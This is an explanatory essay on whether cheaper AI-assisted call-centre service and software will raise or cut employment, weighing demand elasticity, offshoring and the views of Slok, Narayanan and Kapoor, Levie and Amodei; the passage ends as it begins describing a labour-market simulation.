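# How AI could raise employment in outsourcing and software engineering, and what the evidence shows

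## How higher productivity can add or remove jobs

Business-process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another firm, often in another country, to do work such as customer service, claims handling or bookkeeping. The Philippines and India are its best-known centres. The Philippine industry uses a broader term, IT-BPM (information technology and business process management), for all the outsourced services it sells, and call centres are the largest part of it. Call centres, which the industry calls contact centres, handle customers' calls, chats and emails, usually for a client such as a bank or an airline. Software engineering, which involves designing, building and maintaining computer programs, is a separate and much better-paid trade.

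Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do part of the work in outsourcing and software engineering. Economists disagree about how this will affect employment. Some expect cheaper service and code to attract so many new buyers that firms will need more workers. Others expect firms to do about the same amount of work with fewer people, either immediately or after a short rise in employment.

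The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that customer service jobs will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035 (*Customer Service Representatives*, occupational profile, August 2026). It projects that software jobs will rise by 10%, from a base of 1.9 million (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). The Bureau attributes the rise to demand from more connected devices, more AI products and more spending on security.

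### The work and how clients pay for it

Call-centre agents answer questions about bills and orders, reset passwords, arrange refunds and take complaints. Some also make sales or collect debts. Back-office staff do work customers do not see, such as data entry, invoicing and claims processing. One company often supplies both. Concentrix, a large Californian outsourcer, has about 455,000 staff in 74 countries, more than half of them in Asia-Pacific, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for the year to November 2025. They handle customer service, sales, debt collection, content moderation and financial-crime checks for over 2,000 client companies.

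Clients may rent a team at a rate per full-time worker, buy hours, or pay for each transaction. The research firm Gartner's listing, *Concentrix Customer Management Center BPO*, gives all three as typical options. Concentrix earns about 99% of its revenue from contract rates for staffing hours or customer transactions. *The Outcome Trap*, from the trade outlet Outsource Accelerator, reports that the industry association in the Philippines is preparing buyers to move from billing per worker to billing per resolved case or ticket. It does not measure how many contracts have changed.

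The unit of billing decides who benefits first when AI speeds up the work. If agents finish cases faster, a client that pays by the hour buys fewer hours for the same number of cases, so its cost per case drops at once. A client that pays per resolved case sees no change in its bill, and the supplier keeps the gain until a rival offers a lower price or the contract comes up for renewal. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers, here the client companies, as a lower price. Concentrix's clients can typically cancel on 30 to 90 days' notice, so a supplier whose rivals have the same tools probably cannot keep a large saving for long.

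### What software engineers do besides writing code

The Bureau says of software developers that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". They also find out what users need, design a system and plan how its pieces fit together, test it, document it, and maintain it after release. Estimates of the share of time spent coding depend heavily on the definition. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers' working weeks, put coding at about 11% of their time, meetings and communication at 12%, debugging at 9%, designing new systems at 6% and reviewing colleagues' code at 5%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which gathers several such surveys, attributes the 11% figure to 484 Microsoft developers and reports two other surveys at 16%. It also cites a figure above 60% for a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). *Developers'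 Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of 21 developers, put writing code at 29%.

These shares limit how much an engineer's output can rise when AI speeds up coding. If writing code takes 11% of the week and AI cuts that to nothing, the engineer can produce about 12% more. At 29%, the limit is about 41% more. If AI could do everything in the broad definition, the remaining 40% of the week would support two and a half times the output. The lower limits already look dated, because developers in the field study used AI almost as much for tests and debugging as for writing code. Other tasks can also take more time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, 82% reported spending less time writing code by the second. Reviewing code was the only activity that respondents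 on average rated as taking slightly more time than before.

### The condition for more jobs

Employment in any industry obeys an identity:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

If output per worker rises by 15% and total output rises by 15%, employment stays the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), productivity gains can raise employment or wages if demand for the output grows at least as much. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) applies this relationship to American manufacturing. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but cotton cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, and employment in the mills grew rapidly.

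The next step is to work out how much output will grow, and for this economists use the *price elasticity of demand*: the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Let output per worker rise by a small percentage, g. With wages unchanged, the labour cost of a case falls by about g. Labour is only part of the cost, alongside offices, software and management, so the full cost of the case falls by labour's share of cost times g. The price falls by the pass-through times that amount. Buyers respond by purchasing more, and the extra quantity is the elasticity times the fall in price. Subtracting g, because each worker now does more, gives the change in employment:

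change in employment ≈ (elasticity × pass-through × labour's share of cost − 1) × g

The step from cost to price assumes that the price starts close to cost. This is a fair assumption for outsourcing. Concentrix's operating costs, excluding a large write-down, were about 94% of its revenue in 2025. Bessen assumes that competition makes firms pass on the whole saving and that labour is the only cost, so the bracket becomes the elasticity minus one, and jobs grow whenever the elasticity exceeds one.

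Researchers have measured productivity gains of about 15% among support agents with an AI assistant. If labour makes up 0.7 of cost and clients receive 0.8 of the saving, a 15% gain lowers the cost per case by 10.5% and the price by 8.4%. If the elasticity is 1, clients buy 8.4% more service and employment falls by about 6.6%. If the elasticity is 2.5, they buy 21% more and employment rises by about 6%. Employment stays the same at a break-even elasticity of 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8), or just under 1.8. The formula behind these figures is meant for small changes, and 15% is rather large for it, but an exact calculation with a constant elasticity gives similar results, with a fall of 6.2%, a rise of 5.1% and a break-even elasticity of 1.84.

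The labour share and the pass-through in this example are illustrative, though some evidence supports the labour share. Concentrix's cost of revenue, which is mainly the pay of the people who deliver the service, was 65% of revenue in 2025 and about 69% of operating costs before the write-down. The pass-through of 0.8 is a guess. The break-even elasticity would drop to about 1.4 if clients received the whole saving and rise to almost 2.9 if they received half. Like a lower pass-through, the fee for the AI tool raises the break-even elasticity, because it uses up part of the saving.

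These terms apply differently to software, because much of it is never sold. Computer systems design firms employ 29% of American developers and software publishers only 10%. Many of the rest work for banks, insurers, manufacturers and other firms that build programs for their own use. For these firms, the "price" is the internal cost of a project. Each firm is its own customer and keeps the whole saving, so pass-through is close to complete. The elasticity measures how many more projects managers approve when each one costs less.

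How large are elasticities in practice? Bessen's rough estimates for three American industries fall steeply over time.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

All three began above the break-even point in the worked example and ended far below it. The figures show that the same kind of technical progress can add jobs in one period and remove them in another. Bessen warns that AI may enter markets with quite different buyers, so the figures are not a forecast for call centres or software engineering.

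The formula also leaves out some ways in which demand can change. Technology can improve a service, through faster answers or better tailoring, as well as lower its price. Buyers may then want more at the same price, which would help employment. A more serious omission for workers is *full automation*, in which AI completes a task with no worker involved. The formula describes *assistance*, where AI helps a worker who still handles the task. If AI instead resolved 30% of a call centre's cases alone, including 30% of any new cases, the total would have to grow by 43% to leave the human agents with as many as before. Concentrix already reports that self-service is taking the simpler requests and reducing call volume, while the remaining conversations get longer and more complex. The extra staff time per case partly offsets the loss.

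For this reason, some economists add another condition to the one about price. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that demand for an occupation will expand when buyers are sensitive to price and employers cannot easily substitute technology for the worker. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* considers both price sensitivity and the number of different tasks in a job. AI that fully takes over one task among many can still lead to more hiring, because the worker spends the freed time on the others, but in a job with only a few tasks there is less left to do. On this reasoning, an engineer who designs, tests and maintains systems has more protection than an agent who only resets passwords.

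Bessen's history is somewhat reassuring. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But the machines in that period nearly always took over only part of a job, and Bessen limited the argument to ten or twenty years because AI might later replace many occupations outright. In those occupations, demand for the service would no longer affect employment.

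### One country's jobs and the world's

The elasticity in the formula depends on whether the price falls everywhere or only in one country. If customer service becomes cheaper everywhere, clients can respond only by buying more of it. If it becomes cheaper in one country, they can also move existing work there from other countries or from their own staff at home. Lower pay abroad already gives clients a reason to move work. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, puts Philippine call-centre pay at roughly $243 to $1,948 a month and the American average at about $2,866.

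The demand elasticity a single country faces is therefore roughly a weighted average of two elasticities. The elasticity of world demand is weighted by the country's share of the world's work, and the elasticity of clients' switching between suppliers is weighted by everyone else's share. For a country with a tenth of the market, switching matters far more. If world demand has an elasticity of only 0.5 and the switching elasticity is 3.25, the country faces an elasticity of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.25, or about 3.

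Suppose the world needs 1,000 units of customer service, one worker handles one unit, and the Philippines does 100 of them. AI raises output per worker by 15% and lowers the price by 8.4%, as in the earlier example. If only Philippine suppliers adopt it, their work grows by 25 units, of which 4 are new demand and 21 come from suppliers elsewhere. If every supplier adopts it, none gains a price advantage and no work moves between them.

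| | Before AI | Only Philippine suppliers use AI | All suppliers use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine work (units) | 100 | 125 | 104 |
| Philippine workers | 100 | 109 | 91 |
| Workers elsewhere | 900 | 879 | 815 |
| World workers | 1,000 | 988 | 906 |

In the middle column, Philippine employment rises by 9% while the world loses 12 jobs. Someone with only Philippine data would conclude that AI creates call-centre work. In the last column, with the same technology and buyers, Philippine employment falls by 9%, because the high elasticity applied only when the Philippines had an advantage that other suppliers lacked.

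A country can keep an advantage after everyone has AI if the technology helps it more than its rivals. This is most likely to happen through language. Concentrix sells clients a tool that adjusts speech to make pronunciation clearer, and such tools make a distant agent a closer substitute for a local one. Work could then move to the Philippines even if the price fell equally everywhere. Part of this gain would again come from jobs lost elsewhere.

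Bessen's textile and steel estimates show the same mechanism in a country that lost work to others. The model, which predicts employment from demand and productivity, closely matches American employment for many decades. Actual employment then falls below its predictions after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel, when globalisation moved work abroad.

### What the Jevons paradox does and does not imply

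People who expect AI to create jobs often appeal to the *Jevons paradox*, in which total use of a resource rises after it comes to be used more efficiently. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865. Britain burned far more coal even though James Watt's steam engine needed less of it for the same work. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* that people would find more uses for steam power as engines became more efficient. He also applies the idea to programmers. If one programmer can do the work of five, a firm might dismiss four of them, or software might become so cheap that buyers want far more of it.

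The best-known application of Jevons's argument about coal to employment comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. According to Fortune (2026), Slok argues that as AI lowers the cost of professional work, the market for it expands, and the number of firms and workers grows too. He calls this the "Jevons employment effect".

Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase total coal use, but it is disputed whether the same holds for labour. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, clients buy 8.4% more customer service after AI makes it cheaper, while the number of workers falls by 6.6%. Output rises and employment falls in this way at every elasticity between zero and the break-even point of about 1.8. Evidence that companies now handle more calls or write more code therefore does not show whether they employ more people.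 With full automation, the gap between output and employment can widen without limit, since AI may supply all of the additional output. *The Jevons Misunderstanding* mainly objects that demand can grow without the extra work going to people.

Even the expansion in use is uncertain. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to automated evaluation, warns against treating the analogy as a law, because the size of the response depends on demand, substitutes and the activity's other costs. In software, someone still has to specify the program, check it and keep it running, and if those steps stay expensive, the price of a finished system falls much less than the price of code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that lower costs could make software worthwhile for individual or temporary needs that did not justify the expense before, but treats the size of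 that new demand as an empirical question.

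## The case that cheaper service and cheaper code create jobs

People who expect AI to add jobs rely on three mechanisms and often combine them. Lower prices may increase demand by more than AI increases output per worker. AI may let companies move work to countries with lower pay, which adds jobs there and removes some elsewhere. Parts of the work may still need a person, so machines cannot meet all the extra demand. These mechanisms depend on different facts about buyers, competitors and the technology, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

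### More customers and more channels

Apollo's *The Jevons Employment Effect from AI* (2026), by Slok, makes the argument for professional work, using lawyers, accountants and consultants as examples. Slok expects the new firms to include startups run by recent graduates, who can now compete with established firms on certain tasks. Slok thinks this probably explains why unemployment has fallen more among young workers, and also cites the record number of new American businesses. Both trends could have other causes, and Slok's chart of the employment effect is an illustration, not a plot of data.

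By May 2026 Slok had applied the argument to call centres. "Lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions," the economist wrote in a passage Rogelberg quotes. Slok expects companies to serve more customers, open more channels and enter more markets. A retailer that answers small customers only by email might add a chat line, or a manufacturer might start supporting buyers in a country it had considered too small to bother with. Slok's evidence is that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, a period that began well before today's AI assistants.

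This works only if clients buy much more service when the price falls. In the earlier worked example, an 8.4% price cut would have to bring in 15% more interactions just to keep employment level. The head of thematic investing at Apollo, Slok's firm, doubts that it would. In *AI's Labor Ambitions* (2026), their example of a market that shrinks as it gets cheaper is customer service, because the number of support requests stays the same. The contrasting example is wealth management, where automated advisers made advice cheap enough to attract people who had never bought it. According to the same article, US airlines improved their productivity by about 30% over three decades, and real ticket prices fell by 40%, because competition forced the airlines to pass the savings on to customers.

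The two Apollo writers agree on the theory but disagree about the elasticity of demand for customer service. The sceptic has a point, since people contact a company about problems such as a wrong bill or a late parcel, and cheaper agents do not cause more of these problems. But companies choose how many problems to answer, and many hold the number down with long waits and short opening hours. Cheaper service could release this unmet demand, though probably only once, because no backlog would remain after the queues cleared. Slok's argument would fail for call centres if the price per interaction fell while the total number of interactions, including those AI handles alone, barely grew.

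In August, Slok (2026) added a test based on unemployment. *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock?* argues that large-scale displacement of office workers should appear first in the Philippines and India, where outsourcing employs many people. Unemployment in both countries is below its 2021 level, at about 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India. This is a weak test, because the Philippine industry employs only about 2 million people in a labour force of roughly 50 million. If it cut a tenth of its jobs and none of those workers found other work, the national rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. The comparison also starts in a pandemic year, when unemployment was unusually high.

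Slok's position in September was more modest than in April. In Apollo's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026), he expects AI to push down wages in exposed occupations without large job losses. The supporting evidence is an August survey by the New York Fed. Among firms using AI, 34% of service firms and 22% of manufacturers were retraining staff, while 4% and 0% reported layoffs. A question about layoffs would miss firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave. The employment formula assumed that pay stays the same. If pay falls instead, the price of service falls further and employment holds up better, but workers bear part of the cost through lower wages.

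### Trading labour across languages

Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Rogelberg a different explanation for the growth of call-centre work abroad. She said that countries can trade labour more easily once language is less of an obstacle, and that the recent data might reflect this. In the industry's version of the argument, published in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), tariffs and rising labour costs push companies towards cheaper service, and AI raises the quality that offshore centres can offer at the lower cost.

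The precedent for Harrington's idea is a study of the online marketplace eBay. eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator to translate item titles until 2014, when it introduced its own machine-learning system, beginning with English and Spanish to help trade between the United States and Latin America. Dizikes reports in *When machine learning packs an economic punch* that three experts judged the translations, and the share of Spanish titles they accepted rose from 82% to 90%.

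*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) used eBay's records to compare trade before and after the switch, and found that exports rose by 10.9%. (Rogelberg gives 17.5%, the estimate in an earlier version of the paper.) The paper calculated that cutting the distances between countries by 26% would have had the same effect. Trade also increased by about 1% for each additional word in an item's title. This supports the view that translation caused the rise, because a long title gives a poor translator more chances to make mistakes.

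So a fairly small improvement in translation can have a large effect on trade in goods. It is much less certain that the same holds for labour. eBay had to translate a title once, in writing, while a call-centre agent has to understand and answer an annoyed customer in real time. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that the gain came quickly because eBay had to change little else, and that most uses of machine learning need more complicated changes first. Moving customer service abroad does too, since the client has to find a supplier, train its staff and give them access to customer records. On eBay, the software did all the translating and the additional sales went to people with goods to sell, but in customer service, software that can translate a conversation may also be able to conduct it without an agent.

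Harrington's mechanism therefore works only if language or accent is a main reason clients keep work in their own country, and if AI helps foreign agents more than it helps companies do without agents. If translation tools spread but offshore centres did not gain a larger share of human-handled work, the mechanism would be wrong, or at least too weak to matter.

The mechanism could also work against the Philippines. Fluent English is a large part of what Philippine call centres sell. Once software can help agents in any country speak clear English, clients can look for places where pay is lower. Total offshore work would then grow while the Philippines lost some of its share.

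### Cases that still need a person

Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, expects call centres to survive because of AI's weaknesses, and gave Rogelberg several reasons. AI may not yet cope with complicated problems. Agents also tire when AI sends them more cases, which limits how many customers each one can serve. Some companies will want human agents as part of their brand, because customers like to feel that somebody has noticed them. Shestakofsky expects this last reason to hold even if AI learns to solve complicated problems.

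The first of these is a claim about current technology, and it weakens as models resolve harder cases. Fatigue limits the rise in output per worker, so it slows job losses but creates no jobs. The wish for a human voice is the most durable reason, but the client company usually pays for the service, not the customer. The company will spend more on a person only if human service wins or keeps enough business to cover the extra cost. That may well be true for premium banks and hotels, but it seems less likely for a mobile-phone company with millions of customers on cheap contracts.

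Shestakofsky's view would be wrong if companies let AI handle complicated cases alone and lost no customers. Even if the view is right, it explains only why some work stays with people. For employment to rise, demand would also have to grow enough to produce more complicated cases.

### Software projects that never started before

The demand argument is easier to make for software. Aaron Levie is the chief executive of Box, which manages documents for companies and sells an AI agent, so he has an interest in the outcome. In *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, a December 2025 essay, he writes that managers usually think about a project's return, but AI mainly changes the cost of trying it. Large companies can already afford to experiment, he writes, while small ones have to choose between a better website, a new product and someone to answer customers.

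Levie gives the example of a ten-person services firm with no software of its own. Building an app, keeping it running and secure, and adapting it to customers' requests would have taken several people, so the firm never started one. Now one employee can make a prototype in a few days and find out whether it is useful. Levie expects most future AI use to go to work like this, which nobody does today, and predicts that demand in many areas will rise tenfold or a hundredfold, though these multiples are guesses.

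In this argument, the new jobs come from the work that follows a prototype. If the app is useful, somebody still has to maintain it, protect it from attack and fit it into the firm's other work, and Levie says AI is nowhere near doing all this perfectly by itself. Upkeep lasts as long as people use a program, so it accumulates as a firm builds more programs. Suppose an app takes one week to build and one day a month to maintain. A firm that builds one every month spends a week a month on building, and after five months it spends another week a month on upkeep. After two years, upkeep takes almost five weeks of work a month, which is more than a full-time job.

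Levie's argument depends on the new programs staying in use. Many may be small tools that people use once and throw away, which need no maintenance. It also depends on firms paying people to maintain the programs they keep. A ten-person firm that could never afford a software team might hire a contractor for a few days a year, or it might leave the work to an AI agent and accept the occasional failure. The argument would fail if the number of programs in use grew quickly but the hours people spent maintaining them did not.

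Levie also points to marketing, which employed a few hundred thousand Americans in the 1970s and employs a few million today, according to rough estimates from an AI system. Levie attributes the growth to small businesses, which can afford to advertise now that software has made marketing far more efficient. Total American employment roughly doubled over the same period, so cheaper marketing explains only part of the increase.

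Levie adds two points in an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, transcribed in StationLM's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job* (2026). He says clients ask for more once they see what has become possible, so a supplier that automates 90% of today's work finds that the work has grown. He also says companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals and car-making, which could not compete with Google or Microsoft for good engineers, will now be able to carry out their own projects. Some of that second effect would only move engineers from one employer to another.

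Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same case in economists' terms in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They believe that demand for software rises sharply when its price falls (high price elasticity) and that employers cannot easily use AI in place of engineers even when AI is cheap (low *elasticity of substitution*). If both are true, employers would need more engineers to produce the additional software.

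Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on price is the history of programming. The United States had almost no programmers in 1950 and has millions of software workers now, even though programming tools improved throughout. In farming, machines raised output per farmer and most of the jobs disappeared, because people can eat only so much. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable limit for software, whose total quantity has grown about a millionfold. But the cotton and steel industries also grew for decades before demand stopped responding to price, and it was not possible to tell from those years of growth when that would happen.

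Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit in consumer apps, which compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention. In a study they cite, AI led developers to release more mobile apps, but people did not use the apps any more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the growth to come from businesses, which still do many things by hand that software could do. As software development becomes cheaper, total spending on it will rise if the elasticity of demand is above one and fall if it is below one. A fall would be a clear sign that they were wrong.

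### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI replaces engineers poorly. They compare software work to a sandwich with three layers. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is designing and writing it, and the bottom is delivering it, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. AI has greatly reduced the work in the middle. People still have to decide what the software should do, check the result and take responsibility for it, which they can't do well without understanding the code, the business and its customers.

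In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that people are still the bottleneck in the other two layers. Engineers also report that supervising agents is tiring. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, told readers he was mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

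The essay's strongest claim is that better AI will not remove these bottlenecks. In the deciding layer, once AI can make a certain decision well, every company can use it to do so, and that decision no longer gives any of them a competitive advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there will always be harder ones because software keeps getting more complex. For delivery, they rely partly on AI being too unreliable today for teams to release important code without understanding it. They also argue that even if AI becomes reliable, society can choose to keep people responsible through law, professional norms and policy. Liability law already does some of this. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

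Somebody will plausibly remain responsible for important software, but this may take fewer people than it does now. A crane operator replaced a large gang of labourers, and construction sites still had someone in control. If AI gets better at testing and explaining its own code, one engineer may be able to answer for the work that five answer for now, and this would meet legal requirements just as well. A steady fall in the number of engineers per released and maintained product would therefore be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. AI writing all of the code would not be enough, because they already accept that this may happen.

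The two halves of the argument are in some tension. If deciding and delivering still take most of the time, the cost and price of finished software fall only a little. In a simple calculation where labour is the only cost and buyers receive the whole saving, a 30% rise in output per engineer raises employment by 30% if the price elasticity of demand is 2 and cuts it by 12% if the elasticity is 0.5. An eightfold rise in output per engineer raises employment eightfold in the first case and cuts it by 65% in the second. The time people spend deciding and delivering therefore prevents the largest job losses but also most of the potential gains.

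Levie seems to argue for the larger effect. In the interview with Newton, he rejects the idea that writing code was never really the engineer's job. He says engineers spent most of their time writing code, and that this limited what companies could build. If he is right, AI makes software much cheaper and could create very large new demand, but it also takes over engineers' main task. Surveys of working time mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, although counting debugging as coding brings the results closer to Levie's description.

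### Whether people who are not engineers will build the software

The amount of software could grow without creating work for engineers if other people wrote it. With AI, a lawyer could make legal software without learning to program, and would know better than an engineer what lawyers need. Narayanan and Kapoor take this objection seriously but write that they will "bet against it".

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the objection comes from confusing two ways of using AI. In *vibe coding*, a person tells an agent what to make and accepts the result without reading the code. In *agentic engineering*, an engineer uses agents as tools, supervises them and remains accountable for the product. Vibe coding may be fine for a personal tool, but they do not think companies can ship software to customers that way. They cite a dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents in which vibe-coded changes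 introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so the figure may not hold for other developers.

They also point out that people made the same prediction about FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, each of which was supposed to let non-specialists do the work. They say this never happened because making good decisions was harder than learning the syntax. The precedent is useful but not conclusive, because those languages simplified the syntax without helping with the decisions, whereas an AI system can at least suggest a design, point out a security problem or ask what should happen when a payment fails. Levie's ten-person firm also fits the objection better than the reply, since the person who builds the prototype there need not be an engineer.

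Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction may be partly a matter of words. They are confident that people will spend more time getting computers to do new things, but less sure that today's engineers will be the ones who do it. They also expect some engineers to lose out even if total demand stays strong, depending on their employer, location and seniority. The choice of words still affects employment figures, because a lawyer who spends half the week building legal software is counted as a lawyer. Software work could therefore grow quickly while the number of software engineers stayed the same.

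## The case that any rise will be short

Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument that cheaper code creates work for engineers, but he expects it to hold only for a while. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat, on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, that software is in a "centaur phase" in which demand for engineers may go up, but that this phase may be very brief.

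The term comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but for some years afterwards a person working with a chess program could still beat a program playing alone. Players called these pairs centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. The programs kept improving until the person's advice added nothing. Amodei thinks software is at the middle stage, where an engineer with an AI does better than either alone.

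The analogy explains why employers might want more engineers shortly before they need far fewer. It is less useful on timing, because chess centaurs kept their lead for years. Chess also has a goal that never changes, whereas someone has to decide what a hospital's booking system should do.

### From AI-written code to fewer engineers

Amodei gave a fuller version of the argument that month to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he lists the stages on the way to much lower demand:

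- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all the tasks that engineers do today.
- Demand for software engineers is 90% lower.

Amodei complains that people confuse the beginning of this list with the end. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and many people thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He says the prediction came true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but calls it "a very weak criterion". Even when AI does everything engineers do today, he expects them to find higher-level work, such as managing. He also expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but gave Patel no date.

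Amodei has forecast the timing before, saying at Davos in January 2026 that AI could do "most, maybe all" of engineers' current work within six to twelve months, as Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*. The headline goes further than his forecast, because by his own account engineers would still have work at that point.

Early on, AI raises productivity less than its share of the code suggests. Amodei guessed in February that coding models were speeding up AI developers' work by 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. This is a small gain for companies where AI already writes most of the code, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the work is held back by deciding what to build and delivering it. Amodei expects the gain to keep growing as companies remove such obstacles one by one.

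Amodei's January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the history of farming to explain the later stages. Better ploughs made farmers faster at part of the job. Seed drills and threshing machines then did whole parts of it, and farmers concentrated on the rest. A farmer who does only a tenth of the job can do ten times as much of that tenth, so farmers' wages kept rising and perhaps their numbers did too. Once combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits.

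Farmers could move to factory jobs, but Amodei doubts that office workers will be able to switch to new work in the same way, because AI would learn those jobs too. He also expects AI to take over the last tenth of a job much faster than farm machinery did. Developers measure where each model fails, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. For example, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers fixed this quickly, though many people had assumed the problem was permanent.

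This argument is most convincing where developers can tell whether a model got the answer right. Amodei told Patel that he still has a small doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. A decision about what software a company needs is also hard to check, since it may take years to find out whether it was good. Amodei's own reasoning therefore gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support.

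Amodei told Patel that AI's spread through the economy is "fast, but not infinitely fast". A large company has to get a coding agent past its lawyers and security staff and then persuade its managers to pay for it, so it adopts the tool many months after a startup does. In the essay he writes that such delays "merely buy us time", partly because startups with few employees may replace the slow companies.

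Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase, saying that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. Amodei's January essay had already made this argument, describing the expansion as a stage before employment falls, though Lichtenberg presents the remark as a change of position and wonders whether political pressure explains it. Amodei also warned in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". His company has an interest in predicting both growth and job cuts, since it sells coding agents to firms that want to expand and to firms that want to cut staff.

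### How one technology can raise and then cut employment

The employment formula used earlier works for small changes, but Amodei is talking about very large ones. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the same technology can both raise and lower employment.

Suppose that a unit of software costs 1 when people do all the work. AI then takes over a share *a* of the work at a tenth of the human cost. People do the rest, so the unit costs (1 − a) + 0.1a, or 1 − 0.9a. Assume that the price equals the cost and that the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, so buyers purchase (1 − 0.9a)^−1.5 units. Each unit needs 1 − a of human work. Employment, which starts at 1, is therefore:

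employment = (1 − a) × (1 − 0.9a)^−1.5

| AI's share of the work | Price | Units sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 6.7 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 0.145 | 18 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 28 | 0.28 |

Employment peaks when AI does about 78% of the work and drops below its starting level at about 94%. As AI's share rises from 95% to 99%, the human work in each unit falls by four-fifths. The price falls by only a quarter, because most of it now covers the cost of the AI. Sales therefore grow by about half, which is far too little to make up for the lost work.

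The fall is also much quicker than the rise. If AI's share grew by ten percentage points a year, employment would climb for almost eight years and then lose the whole gain in under two. Nothing in the employment figures from the first seven years would show that a fall was coming, so stable figures today do not count strongly against Amodei. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Amodei's essay agrees that AI is probably not displacing workers yet. But a theory that predicts a rise followed by a fall is hard to test during the rise, which is also a weakness of the theory.

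In this model, AI's share of the work differs from its share of the code. If engineers spend 29% of their week writing code, the highest of the narrow estimates, then AI that writes all the code does 29% of the work, and employment would be about 1.12 and still rising.

Cheaper AI also postpones the fall in employment. If AI cost a hundredth as much as a human instead of a tenth, the price would fall much further, and employment would be 3.6 times its starting level when AI did 99% of the work. Employment would still reach zero when AI did everything.

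Both results depend on demand continuing to rise as prices fall. At 95% in the table, buyers purchase 18 times as much software as at the start. If demand stopped growing earlier, employment would fall sooner.

Now suppose that there is work AI cannot take over, or that people will not let it take over. If AI's share stops at 80%, employment rises to 1.35 and stays there. If it stops at 90%, employment settles at about 1.21. The fall disappears as long as people keep enough of the work, and how much is enough depends heavily on the elasticity:

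| Price elasticity of demand | Highest employment | AI's share at that point | Human share needed to keep employment at or above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 44% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 78% | 6% |
| 2.0 | 2.78 | 89% | 1.2% |

With an elasticity below about 1.1, employment never rises. Call centres could well be in this position if, as the sceptic at Apollo argues, the number of support requests stays much the same when service gets cheaper. Amodei's brief boom would then apply to software, but call-centre employment would begin to shrink as soon as AI took over some of the work, except in countries that gained work from elsewhere.

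### A simulated labour market

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market to test how much demand matters when AI competes directly for jobs. The market starts with 300 people and 25 firms with eight positions each. AI systems then enter as workers, and firms can hire or dismiss them. An AI without a job applies to five firms in every period, while a person has to search and gets about one application through.

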